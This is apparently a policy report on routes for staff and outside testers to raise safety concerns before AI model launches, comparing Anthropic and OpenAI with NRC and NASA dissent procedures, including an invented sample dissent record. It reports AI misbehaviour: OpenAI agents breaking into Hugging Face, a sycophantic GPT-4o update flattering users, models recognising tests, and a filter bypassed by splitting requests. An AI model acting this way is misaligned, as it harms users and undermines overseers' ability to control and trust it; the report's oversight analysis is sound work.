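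Anonymous reporting is weakest at follow-up. Only 31% of anonymous reporters logged back in after filing, and that was the highest rate in five years. Case managers should therefore expect no answer to questions they post to an anonymous reporter. In the week of a launch, they should start checking the claim immediately, using whatever the first message contains.

Organisations confirmed 60% of the concerns that reached them outside their hotline and web form, mostly in person, compared with 39% of web reports and 33% of phone reports. Managers may write down only the more convincing concerns they hear, which would inflate the 60% figure. Even so, the gap is a good reason to keep a record of informal conversations.

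When a launch is imminent, it is usually best to report by name in confidence, because the investigator can ask questions the same hour without the rest of the company learning who raised the concern. The form should list who will see the name and offer anonymity to anyone who is still worried. Someone who starts anonymously should be able to give their name later, through the same messages, to one person they choose.

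## Getting a concern to someone who can delay the launch

A tester's report can affect a launch only if it reaches someone with the power to delay it. At Anthropic, a report normally goes straight to such a person, who also approves releases. At OpenAI, it goes first to a team that has no stated power over releases.

### Anthropic's route

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must receive and address reports of noncompliance, though the company's Integrity and Compliance team is also part of the reporting process. The RSO also approves model deployments, rules on what the policy means, and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. A tester who reports that a launch breaks the policy may therefore be asking the RSO to reverse their own decision.

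The one real advantage of this arrangement is speed. If she persuades the RSO on Friday, the RSO can withhold approval that day without a committee meeting. If the RSO disagrees, she has fewer options. Staff can instead take the concern to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, but the RSP doesn't give that executive any power over a launch, and the executive probably also holds shares in the company.

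When a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. In the separate reporting policy it posted in March, Anthropic promises only that another senior leader will receive such a report, so it needs to reconcile the two documents. It is also unclear whether "conduct" includes approving a release that the reporter thinks is unsafe. If it does, a board member should see most complaints about releases; otherwise, the safeguard covers little beyond personal wrongdoing by one executive.

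Anthropic has to tell the board about a report before the next quarterly update only if it has substantiated the report and found a material safety risk. If management wrongly dismisses a report, the board may not hear about it for three months. The RSP provides no appeal. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

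### OpenAI's route

OpenAI's Compliance team can close a safety concern or escalate it as far as the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

| Who handles the concern | What they can do about the launch | Interest in the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Track the concern, close it or pass it on | None stated, but AIWI could not tell how independent the team is of Legal, HR and executives |
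| Subject experts | Advise Compliance | May have built or tested the safeguard in question |
| Senior leadership | Approve or postpone the release | Responsible for the company's revenue and schedule |
| SAG | Advise leadership | Has usually reviewed the same release already |
| SSC | Delay the release | Sits on the board, above the executives |

Compliance's test is whether the right people have enough information, which suits the case of the tester with the broken filter quite well. The SAG read an assessment in which the filter passed, so it lacked a fact it needed, and Compliance ought to pass her report on. But the policy leaves that to Compliance's judgement and sets no deadline.

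The expert review is the weak point, because OpenAI's promised check for conflicts of interest covers only reports of Misconduct. The engineer who built the filter could therefore be the "relevant subject matter expert" who reviews the complaint about it. AIWI could not tell whether the experts come from inside or outside the company. It also found no appeals process and no way for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome to go directly to the SSC.

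The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn wrote directly to the SSC and the SAG only after their dismissal, in an open letter. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that well-defined internal procedures are themselves a safety mechanism, and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account is disputed, but a direct route to the SSC would help current staff whichever side is right.

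### New powers to stop work in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI made it much easier to stop a training run. In August it extended its monitoring of models that use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), software inspects a model's activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

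OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by 卜, the senior reviewers include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto a run alone. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time.

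Ordinary staff have none of these powers. The closest they come is a rule that a new problem which might invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, must trigger a plan to pause the affected runs. An engineer who found such a hole could cite the rule, but someone else would presumably decide whether the problem was serious enough. OpenAI also wrote the guidelines for training, not for releases.

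In November OpenAI described the Control Room, a system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the announcement, does not mention who may give the instruction. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, wording that commits the company to very little.

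Staff concerns have evidently held up one release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that on 28 September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns raised by its own researchers. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes listen, but it doesn't show that the concern channel works, because the public account leaves out how the researchers raised their concerns, and the company was under heavy outside pressure that month.

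At Anthropic, the RSP in force since July gives staff more choice over who receives a concern, but no power to delay a release. Anthropic does commit to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead over competitors or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. An employee would struggle to invoke either condition, because both depend on what other companies have built.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That document would be a good place to give staff the right to have a request to delay a launch considered.

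### Who should receive a report and who should decide

OpenAI prefers to settle safety concerns in ordinary discussion because evaluating them can be "a high context endeavor". A compliance officer who has never run a red-teaming exercise can't tell whether a transcript shows a serious failure or a harmless oddity, and would have to ask someone who can. But the people with the most context are usually those who built the safeguard, wrote the assessment or promised the launch date.

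Investigating a concern and deciding how to respond can be separate jobs. Engineers who know the system can establish what it does, and someone without a stake in the launch can decide what to do about it. There are five obvious candidates for the second job.

A **safety executive** understands the evidence and can act at once, but has often approved the release or will have to defend it, and works every day with people who want it released. A bonus that depends on launches makes this conflict worse. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet, but a safety executive in such a culture would struggle to delay a flagship model alone.

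A compliance team is good at tasks that engineers tend to neglect, such as logging reports, keeping names confidential and chasing replies. It rarely has the technical knowledge to overrule a research director or the authority to stop a launch. It should run the channel, but someone else should decide whether to delay a launch.

The **legal department** knows the statutory duties and can often keep its advice confidential through legal privilege. But AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower". AIWI also points out that OpenAI doesn't promise not to invoke privilege over discussions of a report, which could deprive the reporter of evidence if she later sued for retaliation. OpenAI's 2024 policy ran its reporting channel through the legal team, which Transformer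 called a major conflict of interest. The 2026 policy moved the central role to Compliance.

One reply to this criticism is that a company lawyer's client is the company, not its chief executive, and a dangerous release can hurt the company badly. A good general counsel may be the person most willing to tell a chief executive to wait. But the lawyer will focus on what the company might be liable for, and a model can be dangerous without creating much liability, so lawyers should advise the person who decides whether to delay a launch rather than make the decision themselves.

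A board committee is the only internal body that can overrule the chief executive. Its members work part-time, know the least about the model and may take days to convene. The committee suits appeals better than first decisions, provided one member is on call in the week of a launch.

An **outside body** has the least to gain from the launch. Anthropic's rules for selecting outside reviewers of its Risk Reports would be a good starting point for choosing one. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there, and the organisation's income should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. But these reviews are too slow for a launch, because reviewers get 30 days to comment.

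Outside assessors who already work inside a developer could respond faster. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to place assessors inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The most relevant restriction, according to the text that HeadTopics reposted under the same title, is that assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without its pre-approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes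 it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

A worried employee can't use the assessors as a confidential channel, and the assessors can't stop a release. These limits are not necessarily a fault in the programme, because the assessors' job is to test OpenAI's claims about its models.

The best combination for a large developer is probably a compliance team that runs the channel, an engineer from another team who checks the facts, and a safety executive with no bonus tied to launches who decides whether to delay the launch. A board member would hear appeals. At Anthropic, an executive other than the RSO would decide on reports about releases the RSO has approved. A small developer may have nobody who fits, and could give the decision to a board member advised by an outside expert on retainer.

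### From Thursday evening to Tuesday morning

Suppose the tester files her report about the filter, by name and in confidence, at 8 p.m. on Thursday, and the launch is at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. That leaves 110 hours, with only two working days, Friday and Monday. The table shows how each company's promises and the legal deadlines would apply if they covered her report.

| Promise or rule | Latest date it allows | Compared with the launch |
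|---|---|---|
| OpenAI acknowledges a report of Misconduct within two business days | End of Monday | The evening before |
| EU: acknowledgement within seven days | The following Thursday | 2 days after |
| OpenAI gives an update on Misconduct within 30 days | A Saturday | 25 days after |
| SB 53: monthly update to the reporter | About a month after filing | Nearly four weeks after |
| EU: feedback within three months of acknowledgement | Over three months after filing | About three months after |
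| Anthropic updates its board quarterly | Up to three months after filing | Up to nearly three months after |
| OpenAI tells the reporter of a safety concern when its review ends | No date | No limit |

Only the first deadline falls before the launch, and it requires just a confirmation of receipt. That deadline doesn't apply to her report, which isn't about Misconduct. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, which could mean Friday morning, but it doesn't specify a number of hours.

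These time limits are maximums, and a conscientious team would move much faster. OpenAI's Compliance team commits to helping ensure "timely consideration". But a team that took three weeks would not have missed a deadline, and by then the model would have launched and the company would be deciding whether to withdraw it.

### When good metrics outweighed testers' unease

Sometimes a concern reaches the right people in time and the launch still goes ahead. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

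Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who had tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time with each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while others were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these checks. OpenAI then considered whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone, and decided to launch because users had responded well.

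The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The good A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI thinks the update went wrong partly because it had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied on the same kind of ratings, so it tended to favour the overly agreeable answers it needed to detect. The expert testers, however, could notice that something was wrong without being able to name it.

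A faster reporting route would not have changed the outcome, since the people deciding already knew the testers were uneasy. They lacked a way to act on a vague concern short of cancelling the update. A hold of two or three days would have let someone ask the testers for examples and build a rough test. This might have worked, though the signal seems clearer in hindsight than it was. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

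OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. This was a real concession, because it lets testers' judgement count against favourable metrics. But the company kept the decision for itself and gave testers no vote, no right to a written answer and no way to ask for a hold.

### A procedure tied to the launch date

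OpenAI's 30-minute rule for automated alerts is a useful model here. When an experienced tester, rather than software, suspects a problem, nothing pauses while she waits for an answer. Half an hour would be far too short for a launch decision, which also involves customers and announcements, but the launch should still wait if nobody has answered a serious concern by a set time.

For the tester's report, a workable timetable might be:

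1. **Thursday, 8 p.m.** The form asks when the launch is due. Because the answer is less than a week away, the system pages a member of staff on call. Anthropic could extend its emergency alerting system to do this.
2. **Thursday, 10 p.m.** The person on call confirms receipt, checks that the report makes a claim someone could examine, and tells the decider. The developer named this decider before the launch week began, along with a deputy.
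3. **Friday, noon.** An engineer who didn't build the filter tries to reproduce the failure with, say, 50 split requests.
4. **Friday, 5 p.m.** The decider chooses between no hold, a partial hold and a full one, and tells the tester why.
5. **Monday, noon.** She gets a written answer covering any patch and its test results. The people approving the release get the same answer.
6. **Monday, 6 p.m.** If she disagrees, she can appeal to the board member on call, who replies before the launch.

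If the decider has made no decision by 10 a.m. on Monday, a day before the launch, the hold should start automatically.

**When to hold.** The decider should order a hold when a concern (1) is specific enough to check, (2) would, if true, contradict something the approvers relied on or reveal a breach of the safety framework or the law, and (3) can't be settled before the launch. The concern about the filter meets the second condition because the approvers read that the filter had passed. Whether it meets the third depends on how Friday's patch performs over the weekend.

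A vague concern needs a different test, because the GPT-4o testers' concern would not have met the first condition. When two or more experienced testers independently report the same unease, the decider could order a short hold solely to find the cause. If nobody finds one within 48 hours, the release would go ahead.

A developer often doesn't need to delay the whole launch. It could launch on schedule with all requests about industrial control systems blocked, or give the model only to a small group of trusted customers. Partial holds like these are easier to approve than a full delay. A developer can't enforce these limits once it publishes a model's weights, so it should hold that kind of release for longer and on weaker evidence.

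**When a hold ends.** A hold could last 72 hours, and the decider could renew it once with written reasons. One report could then delay a launch by at most six days, unless the board committee extended the hold. The time limit makes managers less afraid to grant a hold. But a hold should never lapse automatically, because a team could then just wait for it to expire. When time runs out, the decider must either lift the hold in writing or send the question to the committee.

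**Preventing frivolous holds.** Executives will worry that staff who want AI development to slow down in general might report a concern about every launch. There are many such staff. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. The conditions above should stop most of these reports, because "AI is moving too fast" is not a claim about one release. The tester also can't impose a hold herself, and a second report on the same point should require new evidence.

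The developer should not punish people for being wrong. OpenAI's definition of bad faith, raising concerns that a person knows to be false or misleading, sets the right limit. Some delay from honest but mistaken reports is normal, and the company can estimate it in advance. Suppose a developer has 20 releases a year, staff report concerns about ten of them, and four of those reports lead to holds averaging two days. If only one of the four reports is correct, the company has accepted eight days of delay to catch one bad release. By comparison, the GPT-4o update was in full use for about three days before OpenAI began withdrawing it, and restoring the old version took another day.

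## Recording dissent in the release decision

Staff who still disagree after a fair hearing need a way to document their dissent. They sign a statement, which is kept with the release record, and whoever made the decision answers it in writing.

An investigator checks whether the claim in a report is true and can close the report without involving the people who approve the launch. A dissenter may agree with those people about every fact and still think they are making a mistake. She also has to give her name, because the decision-maker needs someone to reply to and has probably heard the argument from her already.

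The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has run procedures of this kind for decades. Staff can object to a draft through "non-concurrence", and to a position the agency has already adopted through a "differing professional opinion". In March 2026 the agency revised the programme to shorten each case, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The steps below come from its 2020 and 2023 directives, so some of the time limits may have changed.

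### Objecting to a draft at the NRC

Before an NRC manager signs an important document, colleagues with relevant expertise have to sign off on it. NRC (2020) sets out what happens when one of them refuses:

1. **Discussion.** She first raises the disagreement with her supervisor, unless something prevents it.
2. **Filing.** Once the draft is going round for sign-off, she can give notice that she intends to object. She then normally has five business days to submit a form with her reasons, the effect on the agency's mission and her proposed alternatives. She can ask for a written evaluation.
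3. **Supervisor's comments.** Her supervisor adds a view and may join the objection.
4. **Evaluation.** A senior manager, ranked above the person who will sign the document, oversees the response and appoints a neutral coordinator. The coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with her, then writes an evaluation that an independent reader could follow.
5. **Recirculation.** Everyone on the sign-off list receives the draft again with the completed form, and people who had already agreed can change their minds.
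6. **Signature.** The document's signer waits until the senior manager has signed the form. In the rare case that cannot wait, the signer must first consult the head of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme.

Agreeing on a summary with the person who raised the objection prevents managers from answering a weaker argument than the one she made. Recirculating the objection matters even more for an AI release, because an advisory body may have approved the model before anyone objected.

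The document's due date sets the schedule, rather than a fixed time limit, and managers are supposed to extend it if they need to. They must not hold the objector responsible for the delay, but she still has to do whatever work the final decision requires of her.

The procedure has a gap that a developer should not copy. An employee who disagrees can ask to come off the sign-off list instead, and the agency removes her name from the document. Her supervisor has to tell the signer why, but nobody has to write the reason down.

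Completed non-concurrence forms can become public. NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025), a form from April 2025, records an employee's objection to the agency's answer to a request for a legal interpretation about the BWRX-300, a small reactor design. The employee "continued to non-concur" at the end of the process, and the agency still cleared the form for publication.

### Challenging a decision already made

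A differing professional opinion goes through a longer procedure, which NRC (2023) describes with a target for each step.

| Step | Who acts | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Programme manager decides whether the case qualifies | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | Programme manager brings the filer and the decision-maker together | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | Managers and the filer; normally three members, one from the filer's list | 10 |
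| Panel's report | Panel investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy | 30 |
| Appeal | Filer has 15 days to appeal; the agency's top staff official or the Commission decides | 77 from filing |

A case that used all the time allowed would take 227 business days, or about ten months. Senior officials can act sooner if there seems to be an immediate danger, but the procedure is too slow for someone worried about a launch a few days away. It suits disputes about a model already in use, or about a testing method that the developer will apply again.

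The panel is fairly independent. Its members have no authority over the filer and, as far as possible, none helped form the position she disputes. The panel should not consider her qualifications or motives. But its recommendations don't bind the decision-maker, whose own office usually wrote the disputed document. The appeal, which an agency review in NRC (2002) had recommended adding, is therefore important. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

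When the case closes, the filer can ask the agency to publish the file, with her name removed if she prefers. Management decides whether to publish it. The agency keeps the files for 30 years.

Two cases described by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, show how much depends on the panel. One concerned the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, whose owner wanted to keep operating for up to 62 days with an emergency generator out of service. The group's *NRC's Decision Making* reports that managers picked three panel members besides the filer's candidate, and that most of the three sided with the managers. The panel still made 18 observations about how the agency had handled the request, and recommended clearer guidance if such requests became more common.

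The other filer thought the NRC had been too strict in citing the Cooper plant in Nebraska for five violations in 2017, arguing that no rule covered the matters in question. The panel apparently agreed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. An AI developer should likewise let staff record objections that a safeguard is pointless or that a model is being held back without good reason. That would also make it harder to dismiss the procedure as a tool for people who want to slow everything down.

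### What the NRC's reviews found

Few people file non-concurrences at the NRC, which has several thousand staff. The agency's published chart of filings from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that ends at 25 a year.

People who filed differing professional opinions and stayed at the NRC seem fairly satisfied. In a survey reported in NRC (2014), the agency contacted the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, eight said they had been understood and treated fairly, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey left out anyone who had resigned, and they may well have been the unhappiest.

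Other staff are much warier. Only 15% of the NRC's workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through the programme, according to surveys cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*. Some of the rest probably prefer to talk to a manager, but a procedure that 85% of staff would avoid misses some serious disagreements.

The most thorough review is Harrison's *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), an internal NRC report that collected more than 400 complaints and 200 suggestions from interviews, surveys and written comments. Filers mostly complained about effectiveness, including whether reviewers were independent and objective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about how much staff time the cases took. Harrison called this conflict the project's biggest challenge, because the agency had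 to make the procedures more effective while using less staff time.

The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to test the others, so these reviews do not show how often dissent changes a decision. A low rate would be hard to interpret, because managers might be ignoring good objections or settling them in discussion before anyone files. Senior managers told Harrison that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to be heard and answered.

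Harrison recommended matching the effort to the importance of the issue, for example by letting a decision-maker settle a repeated objection without a new panel. The agency adopted several of the proposals, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) urged it to continue scaling its responses in this way. The review also looked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where a manager who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. Staff survey results there improved after the FDA made differing opinions more visible.

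### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA's procedure is simpler and depends more on who employs the dissenter. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board that investigated the accident recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, with no responsibility for its schedule or cost.

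NASA now has two chains of command on each project. Programme managers answer for cost, schedule and results. Engineering, safety and medical specialists, known as technical authorities, report up a separate line to NASA's administrator and can refuse to waive a technical requirement.

Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or raise a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management in both chains, and the level above that is told. In an urgent case, the parties can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. The manager's answer goes to the dissenter and into the project's records, and the dissenter can keep appealing as far as the administrator.

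The joint statement of agreed facts would be very useful at an AI developer, where people often argue for days before finding out that they disagree only about how much risk is acceptable. NASA has little evidence on outcomes, though. Harrison noted that the agency's only measure of how well its procedure performed was a set of questions in its safety culture surveys.

### What AI developers offer

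If members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) disagree about a release, the leaders they advise need to know, because a narrow majority and a unanimous view call for different amounts of caution. Anthropic comes closer to documenting dissent by inviting staff to comment on a draft Risk Report, since the comments reach its top executives and board. But the comments are about a risk report rather than a particular launch, and leaders can receive them without answering.

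OpenAI disclosed its internal testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update that flattered users only after it had withdrawn the update. A record made before the launch would have been more useful, because the people approving the release would have had to explain why users' ratings outweighed the testers' judgement.

Anyone judging a developer should ask to see the template for its release decisions. It should include space for minority views and a required response from whoever overrules them, and both should go to the board. The published model report should at least mention that someone objected, even if the details have to stay private.

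### Objections to written dissent

Company lawyers will worry that a written dissent could come out in a lawsuit. A written warning followed by an executive's decision to go ahead would be powerful evidence if the danger caused harm, and no drafting rule removes that risk. But informal messages can come out too, as those of Boeing's simulator staff did, and they usually lack the company's reasons. A careful answer to the dissent, written at the time, may be the company's best defence. The NRC's forms also suggest some sensible limits, such as having filers avoid naming colleagues, leave out insults, and send allegations of misconduct elsewhere. A developer should also keep dangerous transcripts in a restricted store and put only a reference in the record.

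Staff may also file a dissent on every release so that nobody can blame them later. The NRC's small number of dissents suggests that a flood is unlikely, although fear may be keeping the number down. Requiring dissenters to name a test that would change their minds should discourage empty objections. The decision-maker's reply should be just as specific, stating which facts the decision-maker accepts and why they don't justify a delay, rather than only "we have considered these concerns carefully."

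The most serious objection to recording dissent is that it becomes a formality, and a company can launch with a clear conscience because it recorded the dissent. NASA came close to this in June 2006, when its chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam could still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

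That was a defensible use of the procedure. Griffin had to decide openly against two of his most senior advisers, and they explained why they could accept the result. But a developer whose executives overruled every dissent could produce equally complete records. The board should therefore see each overruled dissent before the launch and learn afterwards who was right. Recording a dissent should also never replace a launch hold when the facts are still in doubt.

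### A sample dissent record

After the tester's filter failed, the company corrected its assessment, and everyone approving the release now knows about the failure and Friday's patch. The tester still thinks the patch is too weak. The model, figures and people in this record are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release of Model K to all customers, Tuesday 9 March 2027, 10 a.m. |
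| Filed by | Red-team tester (signed), Monday 8 March, 1 p.m. |
| Claim | Friday's patch does not reliably stop users from getting help with attacks on industrial control systems by splitting a request over several messages. The release should wait until Thursday. |
| Evidence | Before the patch, 31 of 50 split requests got through. Afterwards, 2 of the same 50 did. I wrote 40 new ones over the weekend, and 9 got through. Transcripts are in the restricted store. |
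| Weak point in my case | I knew how the patch worked when I wrote the 40, so most users would probably do worse. |
| Test that would settle it | Two testers who have not seen the patch write 200 new split requests. If 4 or fewer get through, I will withdraw the objection. They can finish by Wednesday night. |
| Decision-maker's answer, Monday, 4:30 p.m. | I accept the figures but not the delay. A control systems engineer read the nine answers and found that eight repeat public manuals. The ninth goes further, and I am accepting that risk for two days. I considered blocking the whole subject, but customers who maintain this equipment start using the model on Tuesday. We will run the test. If more than 4 get through, we will block the subject on Wednesday night. |
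| Tester's response | I still disagree, and have asked the board member on call to rule before the launch. |
| Copies to | Everyone approving the release; the board's safety committee |
| Review date | Tuesday 23 March. We will compare the test result and any misuse with what each of us expected. |

The proposed test is good at separating a strong filter from a weak one. The patched filter has about a 95% chance of passing if it lets 1% of such requests through, but about a 3% chance if it lets 5% through. Her own 40 requests can't settle whether the filter is strong, because one person wrote them all and knew about the patch.

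The record also makes it easy to find the weakest part of the answer. The board member on call could ask why the company can't block the subject for everyone except the customers who maintain the equipment, at least until Wednesday night. That question might never have come up in a conversation between the tester and her lead.

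## Giving outside testers a way to object

A written dissent works for employees because the people approving a release know who they are and have to work with them afterwards. An outside tester may have only one contact at the developer, may never learn who approves the launch, and may have signed an agreement not to discuss the model with anyone else.

Most outside testers' contracts are private, so this table gives the usual position of each group, not any one company's terms.

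| Group | What they see | What they sign | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited individual red-teamers | An early version of the model, and little about the safeguards still to come | A confidentiality agreement, often with a fee | Their contact on the project |
| Contracted evaluation organisations | Several versions, some internal documents, sometimes staff | A negotiated agreement on access, confidentiality and publication | Their contact, sometimes executives or the board, and the public after a review |
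| Government institutes | Models before release, if the company agrees | A voluntary agreement with the company, plus the rules for public servants | The company, their own government, and the public in a report |
| Workers hired through vendors | Prompts and answers, one task at a time | An employment or freelance contract with the vendor | Their supervisor at the vendor, and the developer's hotline if it accepts them |

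Individual red-teamers often know the model's behaviour very well but have the least influence over its release. After OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, two people who had tested it voiced doubts in public. Aviv Ovadya argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that red-teaming had to go further. In the Financial Times (2023), Dan Hendrycks warned about plug-ins, which OpenAI had added after the launch to let ChatGPT act through other companies' services. Both could speak by then, but too late to affect the release decision.

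### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who hosts a podcast about AI, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022 and tried to raise his concerns before the launch. He described this in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

The first version Labenz used would help with almost anything, including planning a terrorist attack. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests. Labenz reports in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that it still failed to refuse when he asked how to kill the most people possible. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch because the good would greatly outweigh the bad, but also that the company was nowhere near having the model under control and that he had seen nothing in the red-team project to suggest it was on track.

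Labenz then asked people he knew in AI safety what to do. Nearly all advised him to stay inside the chain of command and speak to the board, and they put him in touch with a board member. He urged the member to try GPT-4 and form an opinion. By his account, the member had seen a demonstration but had never used the model. A fellow red-teamer he had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation, and OpenAI removed Labenz from the project for talking to outsiders. The board member then wrote that they had heard he was guilty of indiscretions and would pursue the matter internally.

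Neither OpenAI nor the board member seems to have responded publicly to this account, so we have only one side. OpenAI had good reason to stop testers from discussing an unreleased model with friends. But Labenz consulted his friends because he didn't know where else to take his concern, and a named contact on the board would have made those conversations unnecessary.

Labenz was also partly mistaken. In *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview published the following month, he said he had since learned of extensive safety work at OpenAI and thought its leaders were among the most thoughtful in the industry. Red-teamers see the model but not the company's plans for it, so some of their concerns will be outdated or already being addressed. A short written answer in 2022 might have told Labenz about the safety work. The board member didn't need to trust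 him to check his claim, since anyone with access to the model could have asked it the same question.

### Time and access before a launch

Evaluation organisations are better placed than individuals, but they often receive the model late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, sees three drawbacks. Some of the most severe risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't examine. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

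Late testing also makes it harder to object. The developer has probably promised customers a release date, and the testers have no time to repeat an experiment that the company disputes.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, had similar trouble early on. When it tested GPT-4, while it was part of the Alignment Research Center, it concluded that a reliable judgement would require access to the final version and the chance to fine-tune it. METR did its early work under confidentiality agreements, and its staff have warned people not to assume that it oversees every developer and would tell the public about anything alarming.

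Government institutes have more standing, but they too work to the company's timetable. No British law requires developers to submit models to the UK AI Security Institute, so it depends on their consent. The institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They published a joint report four weeks after the release and called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. An institute that found something serious could brief ministers, which no other outside tester can easily do, but it couldn't order the company to delay the release.

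Investigations after an incident can be just as rushed. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and eventually six, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details match what the researchers themselves reported.)

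Even when testers have more time, their results can be disputed. Researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that tests reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings they cover. A developer can use this to dismiss an outsider's bad result as an artefact of the test. The same doubt applies to the good results the developer uses to justify the release, so it should have to explain why it trusts those and not the outsider's.

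### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. At the end of that month, both signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These promises have led to quite different arrangements.

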